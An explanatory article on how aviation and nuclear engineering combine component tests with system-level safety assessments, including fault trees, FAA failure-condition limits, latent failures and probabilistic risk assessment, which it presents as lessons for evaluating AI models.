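# Component testing and system-level safety assessment in aviation and nuclear engineering, and their lessons for AI evaluation

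## What can tests of single parts show, and what can they not?

Engineers use component testing and system-level safety assessment to judge whether an aircraft or a nuclear plant is safe enough to operate. A component test checks one part or subsystem against its own specification, sometimes under heat, vibration or radiation. A system-level assessment analyses how the whole aircraft or plant could cause harm, including through interactions among its parts. Different specialists often do the two, using different methods, and someone has to combine their results. Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) now have a comparable problem. Separate organisations test the same model for its usefulness to someone building a biological weapon, its skill at hacking and its ability to act on its own, but none of these tests alone is enough to judge whether the model is safe in use.

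A pump that supplies cooling water to a reactor may start every time on the test bench, deliver the flow in its specification and run for a thousand hours without trouble. In the plant, water reaches the reactor only if the pump also has electricity, the valve ahead of it is open, the tank has water in it, and a sensor or an operator triggers it at the right moment. Technicians supplied all of these conditions on the bench, so the test is good evidence that the pump works but only weak evidence that the reactor will be cooled.

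### Reliable parts and safe systems

A component is a single part with its own specification, and a system is a defined combination of parts that performs one or more functions. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for makers of large aeroplanes, defines a failure as any occurrence after which a part no longer works as intended, whether it stops or does the wrong thing. It defines an error as a wrong action or omission by crew or maintenance staff, or a mistake in requirements, design or implementation. An error can cause a failure but is not itself a failure. The resulting effect on the aeroplane or its occupants is called a failure condition, which engineers class by severity.

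Reliability is the probability that a part does its job for a stated time under stated conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, and it belongs to the whole system in its setting. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm. A fuel pump that never stops when it should be running is very reliable, but if the pipe downstream breaks, the pump can feed a fire while still meeting its specification. A cabin entertainment screen that breaks every month is unreliable but harms nobody. Even so, the FAA wants evidence that entertainment equipment cannot start a fire, expose passengers to high voltage or disturb systems needed for safe flight.

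That last requirement points to two ways in which a passed test can mislead. First, conditions where the part is installed may be harsher than those in the test chamber, so the FAA asks that conditions on the aeroplane be no more severe than those for which the maker qualified the equipment. Second, a part that works normally may still disrupt nearby equipment, for instance through heat or electromagnetic emissions, and a test of the part alone against its own specification does not include that equipment.

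### Working up from the part and down from the accident

Engineers have two standard ways of connecting what they know about parts to what could happen to the whole system. One is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts with the parts. The analyst lists the ways each part can fail and traces the effect of each failure on the system. For the cooling pump, the list might include failing to start, stopping in mid-run, leaking, and running when it should be off. For each failure, the analyst records the effect on the cooling loop and the plant, and whether anyone would notice. This last entry can reveal latent failures, which neither people nor instruments detect when they occur.

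A failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) can miss failures. According to the FAA, analysts who work up from components typically identify only the dominant failure modes, but an obscure one may defeat the design. The FAA's example is an intermittent short circuit in the path of a monitored signal, which keeps the monitor from catching the fault. Listing every failure part by part is impracticable for modern microcircuits, so analysts list failures of functions instead. They compensate for the lost detail with cautious assumptions, for example that every failure mode leads to the dangerous condition being analyzed. An FMEA also usually considers failures one at a time, so it tends to miss combinations.

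In a fault tree, the analyst works in the opposite direction, starting with the unwanted event and stepping backward to the causes that are necessary and sufficient to produce it (NASA, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, 2002). H. A. Watson of Bell Laboratories developed the technique in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. Nuclear engineers adopted it in the following decade, and *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) set it out for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

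A very small tree is enough to see how it works. A plant has two cooling pumps, either of which can do the job alone, and one power supply that feeds both. The unwanted event at the top is "no cooling water". Below it sits an OR gate: the event happens if the power supply fails, or if both pumps fail. "Both pumps fail" is in turn an AND gate over two basic events, "pump 1 fails" and "pump 2 fails". So the tree has three basic events, and its logic fits on a line:

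no cooling = power fails OR (pump 1 fails AND pump 2 fails)

The analyst uses this to identify the minimal cut sets, the smallest sets of basic failures that together cause the top event. The two here are {power} and {pump 1, pump 2}. The set {power, pump 1} would also stop the cooling, but it is not minimal, because the power failure alone would do so. A minimal cut set with one member is a single point of failure, and IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* treats finding such sets as the most immediately useful result of the analysis.

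Suppose each pump fails on one demand in 1,000 and the power supply on one in 10,000. If the pumps fail independently, both fail together once in a million demands, and the chance of losing cooling is about 0.0001 + 0.000001, or 0.000101. The power supply accounts for 99% of it. If the manufacturer made each pump ten times more reliable and confirmed this in bench tests, the chance of losing cooling would fall by only about 1%. The pump's test report would not show how small the effect is. The calculation also assumes that the pumps fail independently, which would be false if a clogged intake could starve both.

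Nuclear analysts still work this way. The *CSA Tutorial* (2026), training material from the US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), teaches them to use cut sets to check that they have built a fault tree correctly and to find weak points in the modelled system. However, the FAA warns that failure-rate data for components are typically too imprecise for accurate estimates of failure conditions, and asks for caution in the calculation. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, also argued from their work at NASA that analysts can calculate the reliability of a whole system accurately only if few parts interact in any one model and their interactions are simple.

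### Three questions about risk

A fault tree deals with one unwanted event, and a plant has many. The usual frame for putting them together comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, who held that a risk analysis answers three questions:

1. What can happen?
2. How likely is it?
3. If it does happen, what are the consequences?

Each line of the answer gives a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x. The risk is the whole set of these triplets, R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …}. Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it can give the same score to a frequent nuisance and a rare catastrophe. They also distinguished risk from hazard, by which they meant any source of danger. The ocean is a hazard, and the risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat but small in a liner, because the liner is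 a safeguard.

Component tests help answer the second question, how likely a scenario is. For example, they help estimate the probability that a pump fails to start, which analysts then use to calculate the probability of a scenario. They do little to answer the third question, what the consequences would be, and for the first, what can go wrong, they show only how the part itself can fail. Someone has to think of the scenarios, and the list is never complete. Critics of an early US study of reactor accidents worried about scenarios the analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and proposed adding an "other" category to the table of scenarios. Analysts would set its probability from the available evidence, including the fact that no such scenario had yet occurred. This makes the uncertainty explicit so that people can debate its size, but it does not identify the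 missing scenarios.

The definition is still used, especially in the nuclear industry, and *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) builds on it. The problem of the list also remains. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes risk studies in which the owner of Fukushima Daiichi assessed one reactor at a time. The studies considered a loss of power but assumed that a neighbouring reactor could supply some. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, three of the plant's reactors had no neighbour that could supply power.

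### How long would a test have to run?

Suppose the scenarios are right and only the failure rate of one part is unknown. The longer the part runs in testing without failing, the lower the upper bound on that rate. If the part fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of λ at which this probability is 5%. Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/n, so the bound after n hours with no failures is about 3/n per hour.

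A thousand hours of testing without a failure, or about six weeks, support the claim that the part fails no more often than about once in 330 hours. Aviation's guideline for the most serious failure conditions is on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, or one in a billion. Supporting that figure by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is some 340,000 years for one unit running day and night, or 340 years for a thousand units running side by side. The test conditions would also have to match real service.

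For hardware, engineers can test individual parts, whose failure rates of one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand are high enough to measure, and use redundancy to make the system's failure rate much lower, as with the two pumps. This method requires the parts to fail independently. Independence is a reasonable assumption for physical breakdowns if the units have separate housings, separate power and good shielding, but not for design mistakes, because two identical units contain the same mistake.

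### Why software made the problem worse

Software fails because of design mistakes, not physical breakdowns. Two papers in 1993 worked out what this means for testing. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA began from the observation that a program's faults are all present on the first day. The program fails when it receives an input that triggers one of them. Since inputs arrive more or less at random, the failures also look random, and the same exponential formula applies. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight, they calculated that the expected wait for the first failure is 1.14 million years when testing one copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

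They then ruled out the obvious workarounds. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's chance of failure per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to under 0.001 after the sixth. A flight-control program that reads ten inputs a second would need a chance of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. If the trend continued, reaching that level would take 23 repairs, and finding the twenty-third fault alone would take 340,000 years.

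Another approach borrows redundancy from hardware by having separate teams write several versions of the software, which then vote on the output. If the versions fail independently, the calculated failure rate is very low. But Butler and Finelli showed that no feasible test could establish independence at this level. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure. The testers would conclude that the versions were independent and estimate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low.

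Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run ten a second, it would need only about 16 days of testing. An emergency system that rarely has to act is closer to this case than a flight computer is. But Butler and Finelli cautioned that systems with infrequent inputs usually also take longer to process each one, and that somebody has to check whether every answer was right.

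The other paper, Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), considered more kinds of evidence. It used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and revises it as results come in. An observer who begins with no opinion and sees a program run for t hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another t. So a claim that the program will probably last a billion hours needs a billion hours of failure-free running, or a strong belief beforehand. The rest of their argument examines where that belief could come from.

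A company's development record is a natural source of evidence that its next program will be reliable. Suppose its method has produced a sufficiently reliable program n times out of n. If we start with no opinion about the method, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n+1)/(n+2). After ten successes that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next program falls short, and few companies can document even ten successes at the level of reliability in question. Combining a good record with a long test without failures gives more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini judge the increase far too small. Gradually improving a proven design also carries a risk familiar from mechanical structures, where reinforcing one part can shift the strain to another that wasn't designed to carry it.

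They also cautioned that a program's reliability is always measured in a particular environment, and that there was no known way to test in one environment and predict the failure rate in another. This caution applies well beyond software. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) drew the practical conclusion that a claim of dependability must be explicit, since no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

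These arguments have held up with amendments, including some by Littlewood and Strigini, who looked back after twenty years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and found the basic message still valid. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, which weakens the argument that testing would take too long. The doubt is then whether the simulation is faithful and whether the program that marks the answers marks them correctly. They also rejected a common reading of their earlier paper, that software can never earn a claim better than some fixed figure, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

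Experts disagree about whether to use numbers at all. Some practitioners whom Littlewood and Strigini respected thought that assigning failure probabilities to design faults invited self-deception. Others cited the 1993 result in defence of existing certification, arguing that regulators were right not to ask for a demonstration of 10⁻⁹ because nobody can provide one. Littlewood and Strigini accepted neither position. They argued that people who disagree about which practices make software safer are disagreeing about how often it will fail, which is a question about probability whether or not anyone writes the number down. This seems right, but anyone who accepts it will quite often have to report that the evidence is too weak to support the claim. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) then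 examined how to make cautious claims when part of the confidence rests on an expert's judgement.

### Development assurance

Aviation had to certify computers in the meantime, and it does so through development assurance, which is evidence from a disciplined design process that engineers have found and removed errors in requirements, design and implementation. According to the FAA, exhaustive tests and direct inspection can still completely characterise the behaviour of a simple system, but exhaustive testing of an integrated system, or one with complex functions, may be impossible or impractical. It may be impossible because nobody can determine all the states of the system and of the systems it connects to, or impractical because it would take too many tests. The maker may then rely on a rigorous process to keep errors to a minimum.

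The manufacturer writes down every requirement, including those for interactions between systems, and checks that they are complete and correct. Engineers then verify that the design meets the requirements and that a fault in one place does not spread. The work must be more rigorous when a failure could have a worse effect on the aeroplane. Industry standards give the detailed guidance, with DO-178 covering software and DO-254 covering electronic hardware.

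None of this yields a failure rate. In Littlewood and Strigini's reading of the version of DO-178 then in force, regulators required a very low probability of failure, saw that nobody could prove it, and settled for "some other, insufficient method of certification". Their later paper argues that careful practice aims at having no faults at all, so it bears on the probability that the software is perfect, but not directly on how often imperfect software will fail. A program with very few faults might fail once a century or once a week.

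The process leaves two further gaps. Engineers can carefully verify a program against its requirements and still build the wrong thing if the people who reviewed those requirements shared a mistaken view of how the aeroplane or its pilots would behave. And because the severity of a failure's effects determines how rigorous the checking is, an analyst who rates the severity too low also reduces the checking that might have exposed the mistake. Both the requirements and the severity ratings depend on judgements about the whole aeroplane, which no test of a part can supply.

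A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many kinds of tasks and has no single specified function. A domain evaluation tests such a model for one area of risk, such as biology, cybersecurity or autonomous action.

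## How does aviation judge the safety of a whole aeroplane?

The safety assessment of a new airliner starts before there is any equipment to test. Engineers list what the aeroplane has to do, such as climb, steer and stop on the runway, and ask what would happen if it failed at each. The answers determine how reliable each system must be. The manufacturer gives these requirements to the people who design and build the parts, and later checks that the finished systems meet them, individually and together.

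In the United States, section 25.1309 of the airworthiness regulations requires this for large aeroplanes. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) rewrote the section that August. An accompanying advisory circular, AC 25.1309-1B, describes one acceptable way to comply, but manufacturers can propose others. For detailed methods, the FAA refers them to two industry guidelines from the standards body SAE International, ARP4754 on developing aircraft and ARP4761 on assessing their safety.

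### Severity and probability

Under section 25.1309, the worse an effect would be, the less often it may happen. The FAA sorts failure conditions into five classes and gives a guideline for the average probability per flight hour of each:

| Class | Typical effect | Permitted likelihood | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | Any | None |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | Probable | 10⁻³ |
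| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | Remote | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, an overloaded crew, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Extremely remote | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | 10⁻⁹ |

A remote condition may occur several times over the lives of a number of aeroplanes of one type, while an extremely improbable one is not expected to occur on any aeroplane of the type. The numerical limits are approximate, and the analysis of a hazardous or catastrophic condition can still pass with a result up to three times the limit.

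The boundaries between classes are partly conventional. Canada's regulator wanted any death to count as catastrophic, which would have tightened the limit a hundredfold for a failure that kills one person. The FAA declined, citing long-standing practice and the definition used by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

There is also a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however improbable the failure is calculated to be. Engineers must assume that any one part or connection can fail on any flight, and design the aeroplane to survive it. A group of failures counts as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The FAA makes a narrow exception for failures so implausible that any experienced person would dismiss them, but does not accept a probability calculation as a reason to dismiss one. The single-failure requirement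 was left out of section 25.1309 by mistake in 1970. According to the FAA, manufacturers kept following it, and the 2024 rule restored it to the text.

### Following the brakes through the process

Wheel brakes are the industry's standard teaching example. SAE's *AIR6110 Contiguous Aircraft/System Development Process Example* applies the whole process to the brakes of an imaginary airliner. These brakes have normal, alternate and emergency modes, and their parts include pedals, a control computer, hydraulic pumps, valves and an accumulator, which stores hydraulic pressure.

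The manufacturer begins with a functional hazard assessment (FHA) of the whole aeroplane, a top-down review that lists how each function could go wrong and how severe the effects would be. For example, the function of slowing the aeroplane on the ground could fail completely, work only partly, or operate when it shouldn't. At this stage, it doesn't matter whether the brakes will be hydraulic or electric. The FAA wants all the relevant engineering departments to take part, including systems, structures, propulsion and flight test, and asks the manufacturer to consult the regulator early. The review relies on judgement, though the manufacturer may need tests or simulations when the effects of a failure are complicated.

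Severity depends heavily on when a failure happens. Unwanted braking is usually a nuisance while the aeroplane taxis to the gate, but it could be catastrophic late in the take-off run, when the aeroplane is going too fast to stop on the remaining runway. In *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements*, the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson gives a typical requirement for that case: unwanted braking of all wheels must happen less than 5 times in a billion flights. Averaged over a five-hour flight, this is 10⁻⁹ per hour, the limit for a catastrophic condition. But the FAA's current guidance does not let manufacturers average over the whole flight when a failure matters only in one phase of it. They have to divide the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight is, so the same requirement comes to 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, which is above the limit.

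Next, the brake specialists carry out an FHA of their own system. They consider each of its functions together with its other functions and related ones elsewhere on the aeroplane. For example, thrust reversers and ground spoilers also help the aeroplane stop. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that rise after landing and press the aeroplane's weight onto its wheels. Losing two of these systems at once may be intolerable even if losing any one is not. The FAA warns that conditions rated minor or major separately can be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. The manufacturer submits the brake FHA to the regulator, although SAE notes that it can keep other documents in the process inside the company.

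A preliminary system safety assessment then examines a proposed design, using fault trees and the other methods described earlier. Suppose the FHA has rated the loss of all wheel braking as hazardous, with a limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. Suppose also that flights last an hour, the normal and alternate modes are independent, and the engineers leave out the emergency mode as an extra margin. They could then allow each of the two modes to fail about once in 3,000 flights, because 1/3,000 × 1/3,000 is about 10⁻⁷. Dividing the target this way makes it testable, since by the rule given earlier, about 9,000 hours of testing without a failure would support the rate allowed for each mode.

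Engineers do this while they can still change the design. In *Contract-based design and safety analysis of an aircraft wheel brake system*, Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues (2015) modelled five versions of the brakes and compared their fault trees. The study was a joint project of Boeing and Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research institute.

An analyst may also account for how rarely pilots need maximum braking. The FAA accepts a figure of 7 × 10⁻⁶ per flight, or about one flight in 140,000, for take-offs that pilots abandon near the highest speed at which they can still stop. Multiplying this by the probability of losing the brakes gives a tiny probability of both happening on the same flight, but the result is wrong if the two events are connected. For example, a burst tyre could make the pilots abandon the take-off and also cut a brake line.

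### Where equipment tests come in

Suppliers usually build equipment such as the control computer and valves, and test it against the aeroplane manufacturer's specification. They can test for environmental effects using DO-160, a set of standard conditions and procedures covering things like temperature, vibration and electrical interference. A pass does not provide a failure rate, and someone who knows the whole aeroplane still has to check that conditions on board are no harsher than those in the test.

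This check can fail years after an aeroplane enters service. In October 2025 the FAA issued a directive for certain Airbus A330s and A340s, which PolicyRisk's *FAA Orders Airbus Pilots to Update Brake Procedures Now* (2025) summarises. When these aeroplanes fly with the landing gear down, their brake accumulators and a shut-off valve may get colder than the maker qualified them for. The FAA required a change to the flight manual, including an instruction not to fly when a particular landing-gear alert appears.

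### Putting the systems together

Once the design is complete, each team writes a final system safety assessment. It lists each failure condition with its class, probability and supporting evidence, including failure rates and their sources, precautions against shared causes, and anything pilots or mechanics must do. Ground, flight or simulator tests support the claims about how a failure would affect the aeroplane. The analysis does not have to cover every line of code. A system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in the wind, may contain very complicated software, but the FAA notes that its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and no prediction.

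The last step is the aircraft safety assessment, in which the manufacturer examines all the system assessments together to verify that the aeroplane as a whole meets the requirements. This is necessary because an engineer who looks at only one system may have no reason to notice that a failure also affects another. For example, the FAA exempts single brake failures from the probability limits because a separate regulation already ensures that they can at most double the stopping distance. But the exemption doesn't cover a broken hydraulic line in the brakes if it also affects the spoilers.

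The FAA's circular describes this step in only a few sentences, compared with many pages on individual systems. In December 2023, SAE updated its industry guidance with *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft*. The new edition added aircraft-level assessments that practitioners had been doing informally for years, according to *ARP4761A Safety Assessment Structure* by Jama Software, which sells tools for this work. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015), in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, had used the brake example to argue that the earlier edition was too limited for aircraft that depend heavily on software.

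The manufacturer is therefore the integrator, which combines the specialists' results into one judgement. FAA engineers then decide whether the aeroplane complies, or delegate parts of the decision to designees, people the agency authorises to act for it, who are often employees of the manufacturer. This arrangement drew heavy criticism after the two 737 MAX crashes.

The assessment does not assign probabilities to errors by pilots and mechanics, because the FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify them. Instead, pilots, engineers and human factors specialists judge whether a crew would notice a failure and deal with it in time. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analyst may assume that the crew responds successfully. This expert judgement can therefore place a failure condition in a milder class, with a looser limit. In complicated cases, the manufacturer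 may have to confirm the judgement in a simulator or in flight.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The limit for catastrophic conditions dates from the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. At the time, the British Civil Aviation Authority estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and that a tenth of them came from the design of the aeroplane's systems. It therefore wanted accidents from that cause to happen less than once in 10 million hours.

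At first the British standard had only this total for all catastrophic conditions together. But analysing every hazard to show that the sum stayed below 10⁻⁷ proved onerous and somewhat impractical. The regulators therefore assumed that an aeroplane had no more than 100 catastrophic conditions arising from its systems, and gave each an equal share:

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982 and has kept the number ever since.

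Regulators started with a target for the whole aeroplane and divided it among the conditions, which lets specialists work on one condition without knowing the results for the others. But the shares may not add up to the original target. If an aeroplane had 300 catastrophic conditions, each exactly at its limit, every condition would pass, yet the sum would be 3 × 10⁻⁷, three times the target. The total also depends on how engineers describe the conditions. If two teams each list a loss of control caused by their own system, they have two allowances of 10⁻⁹ between them, whereas listing it once would give only one. Conditions that fall well below their limits lower the total.

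The arithmetic also covers only the tenth of accidents that the regulators attributed to systems, and it rests on rough estimates from the 1960s. The FAA describes the values as aids for judging hazards that can be analysed statistically. It says they are not goals for the accident rate, and it does not defend the arithmetic as a calculation of today's risk. It keeps the values because aeroplanes designed this way have had an acceptable record in service. That record is good evidence for the whole method, including the ban on catastrophic single failures and the use of engineering judgement, but much weaker evidence for the number itself. The FAA also tells manufacturers that a calculated 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience suggests the condition can occur.

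### One failure away from catastrophe

Average risk can be low even when a few aeroplanes are in serious danger. The usual reason is a latent failure, which leaves an aeroplane without one of its protections until someone checks. The FAA illustrates this with a hypothetical fault tree for 2.5-hour flights.

One of the tree's minimal cut sets is a pair of failures. The first takes effect as soon as it happens. Its rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour, so its probability on any one flight is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The second is latent, with a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, and mechanics check for it only every 1,000 hours. By the end of that period, the probability that it has already happened is 4 × 10⁻³. The probability of both is:

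2.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 4 × 10⁻³ = 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ per flight

Dividing this by 2.5 hours gives 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is well within the limit. The sum of all seven cut sets in the tree, about 8.9 × 10⁻¹⁰, is also within the limit. The FAA still rejects the pair because the probability of the latent failure is greater than 1 in 1,000.

Of 1,000 such aeroplanes due for their check, about four would already have the hidden failure. On those four, one more failure would be catastrophic, and the crew would have no way of knowing. The average risk is low because the other 996 are in good condition, but the risk to passengers on the four is higher. The manufacturer could reduce the probability of the hidden failure to 1 in 1,000 by having mechanics check for it every 250 hours. The FAA would prefer a monitor that reveals the failure at once.

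The FAA also limits the combined rate of the failures that would be catastrophic once a latent failure has occurred, to about 10⁻⁵ per hour. Elsewhere in the tree, a latent failure has a probability of only 10⁻⁵ because a check takes place every 10 hours. Once it has happened, either of two other failures would be catastrophic, one with a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour and the other with a rate of 10⁻⁵. Their combined rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ exceeds the limit, though the less frequent one would just have passed if the analyst had considered it alone. More frequent checks would not help, because this test assumes that the latent failure is already there. The manufacturer needs more reliable parts or another layer of protection.

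Both limits apply only if the manufacturer has first shown that adding protection is impractical. Adding protection is the better solution, and the FAA illustrates it with Lauda Air Flight 004, which crashed in 1991 after a thrust reverser deployed in flight. The agency attributes the accident to a latent failure combined with one other failure. It then required a third lock on the reverser, so that the same accident would take three failures.

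### Closing the gaps between specialists

Before 2024, US regulations allowed the FAA to certify an aeroplane in which a hidden failure plus one other could cause a catastrophe. They also set different criteria for systems such as engine installations, thrust reversers and flight controls, in sections written when these systems were largely separate. As electronics connected the systems, manufacturers became unsure which criteria applied, and two sets of requirements could both fail to cover a hazard.

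The FAA first tried to fix this problem during the 1990s, when it asked an advisory committee to update the requirements. The committee divided the work among specialist groups for engines, structural loads, flight controls and system design. Each group addressed latent failures in critical systems, but their recommended criteria were again inconsistent. Regulators from the United States, Europe, Canada and Brazil saw the need for a common standard, and in 2006 the FAA had the committee assign the task to a new group that would consider the whole aeroplane. In May 2010 the group recommended one set of criteria for all systems. EASA adopted them in January 2020 and the FAA in August 2024.

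Engine installations now generally have to meet section 25.1309 like other systems, and makers of thrust reversers can choose to comply with it. A new section, 25.302, deals with a gap between systems and structures. Some aeroplanes have control systems that reduce the load on the wings in a gust. If such a system fails, the wings bear more load, so the structural engineers need to know how it behaves when it fails and how likely failure is. The rule requires a safety factor for the wing's strength that depends on that probability.

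The rule also makes maintenance a formal part of the safety assessment. In January 2000 Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed off California, killing all 88 people on board, after the mechanism that adjusts the aeroplane's pitch trim failed. Investigators found that it had worn excessively because it was insufficiently lubricated. Manufacturers must now establish mandatory maintenance tasks wherever the probability of a failure condition depends on them, and publish these tasks among the aeroplane's official limitations.

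Manufacturers disputed how far the new criteria should go. The FAA had proposed a limit of 1 in 1,000 for every significant latent failure that could not practically be eliminated, with exceptions where even that limit was impractical. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, objected that the limit would apply even when three or four more failures would have to occur before anyone was in danger. The FAA agreed and kept the fixed limit only for catastrophic conditions that need just two failures. For other latent failures, manufacturers can use the same figure as one way to show that a failure would not stay hidden for long.

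The FAA expected the final rule to cost manufacturers almost nothing because it closely follows the European one. Most were already meeting these requirements, either to sell in Europe or as normal practice. It will therefore be hard to tell from future accident figures whether the American rule made a difference.

Some hazards remain outside the common criteria. For example, the probability limits of section 25.1309 do not apply when something physically jams a flight control. Manufacturers had generally been unable to show that jams were improbable enough, so the FAA tells them to assume that a jam will happen and to show that the aeroplane can still land. If the jam happens just before touchdown, there may be no time to recover, so for that case the manufacturer has to make the risk as small as is practical.

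## How does nuclear engineering estimate the risk of a whole plant?

Until the 1970s, regulators treated nearly all reactor accidents much as the FAA treats jammed flight controls. They chose a set of accidents, told designers to assume that each would happen, and required proof that the plant would remain safe. Engineers later added probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), a structured estimate of what can go wrong, how likely it is and how bad the result would be. American plants now use both methods.

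The main danger is that the fuel overheats. A reactor's chain reaction stops within seconds of a shutdown, but radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first a few per cent of full power. If the plant loses its cooling water and nothing replaces it, the fuel melts. A very large release of radioactivity is hard to produce in any other way. Engineers therefore devote much of the analysis to estimating how often the core, which holds the fuel, might be damaged.

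### Rules that assume the accident

Engineers call the chosen accidents design-basis accidents. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives examples such as a major rupture in the cooling system or the ejection of a control rod from the reactor. Regulators used engineering judgement to decide which events were credible. They considered a loss of grid power credible, but a meteor strike too unlikely to design for.

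The single-failure criterion requires the designer to assume that one component in the safety systems also fails during a design-basis accident, and to show that the rest can still handle the accident. This is why a plant that needs one emergency pump has at least two. As in aviation, failures that share one cause, such as two pumps flooded by the same burst pipe, count as a single failure.

Parts also have to survive the accident they are there to control. A broken pipe can fill the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, with hot steam and radiation. In those conditions, a motor that has run for years in a cool, dry room may stop within minutes. Equipment qualification tests whether a part would keep working. Typically, a laboratory ages a sample with heat and radiation until it resembles one at the end of its service life, shakes it to simulate an earthquake, and then puts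 it in a chamber of pressurised steam to see whether it still works. The laboratory takes the chamber conditions from an analysis of the design-basis accident, so a mistake in that analysis carries over into the test.

Defence in depth means relying on several layers of protection, so that no one layer has to be perfect. Radioactive material must pass through the metal tubes around the fuel, then the steel vessel and pipes, then the containment before it can escape. Other layers make accidents less likely to start, control those that do, and help people nearby evacuate.

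These rules produced sturdy plants, but they did not establish how likely any accident was, what would happen if two things failed instead of one, or which weakness was most worth fixing. They also drew attention to the largest pipe breaks, on the assumption that a plant that could handle those could handle smaller ones.

In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published an alarming study of the worst damage a reactor accident could do. The AEC had no good way to calculate the probability of such an accident, and some of the experts it consulted refused to give a number. In the mid-1960s a contractor put the probability of a catastrophic accident somewhere between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per year. Bartel points out that, at the lower figure, a reactor would run for some 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The AEC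 did not believe the contractor's estimate, and attributed much of the error to the difficulty of estimating failures with a shared cause.

### Building a small PRA

A PRA begins with an initiating event, something that upsets normal operation. Take an invented plant in which a small pipe break lets cooling water leak out about once in 1,000 years. Assume that the reactor shuts down as it should. Three safeguards then matter:

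1. High-pressure pumps replace the lost water from a tank.
2. If they fail, operators can open valves to lower the pressure, so that a weaker backup pump can push water in.
3. When the tank runs low, operators must switch the working pump to draw from the water that has collected on the containment floor. This is called recirculation.

An event tree starts from the initiating event and follows the success or failure of each safeguard to an outcome. Three safeguards that either work or fail would give eight paths, but only five are distinct here, because the plant doesn't need the backup if the high-pressure pumps work, and recirculation can't help if neither system has put any water in.

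The analyst then draws a fault tree for each safeguard, using failure data from plant records and tests.

High-pressure injection fails if the power supply fails (probability 1 in 10,000), if the valve through which both pumps draw water sticks (8 in 10,000), or if both pumps are unavailable. Each pump is unavailable 1 time in 100, because it fails to start 3 times in 1,000 and is out of service for repair another 7 times in 1,000. A bench test would not reveal the time spent under repair. If the pumps fail independently, both are unavailable about 1 time in 10,000. The probabilities of these three causes add up to 1 in 1,000.

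The backup fails if operators act too late (1 in 100), if its pump fails (1 in 100), or if the shared power supply fails. The total is about 2 in 100. Recirculation fails if operators make a mistake switching over (4 in 1,000) or if a valve sticks (1 in 1,000), for a total of 5 in 1,000.

The human error figures are the least certain. Analysts usually break a task into steps, take error rates from simulators or past events, and adjust them for things like time pressure and confusing instruments. Aviation safety assessments leave these figures out.

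| High-pressure pumps | Backup | Recirculation | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Not needed | Works | Safe | 9.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Work | Not needed | Fails | Core damage | 5.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fail | Works | Works | Safe | 8.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Fail | Works | Fails | Core damage | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Fail | Fails | Cannot help | Core damage | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |

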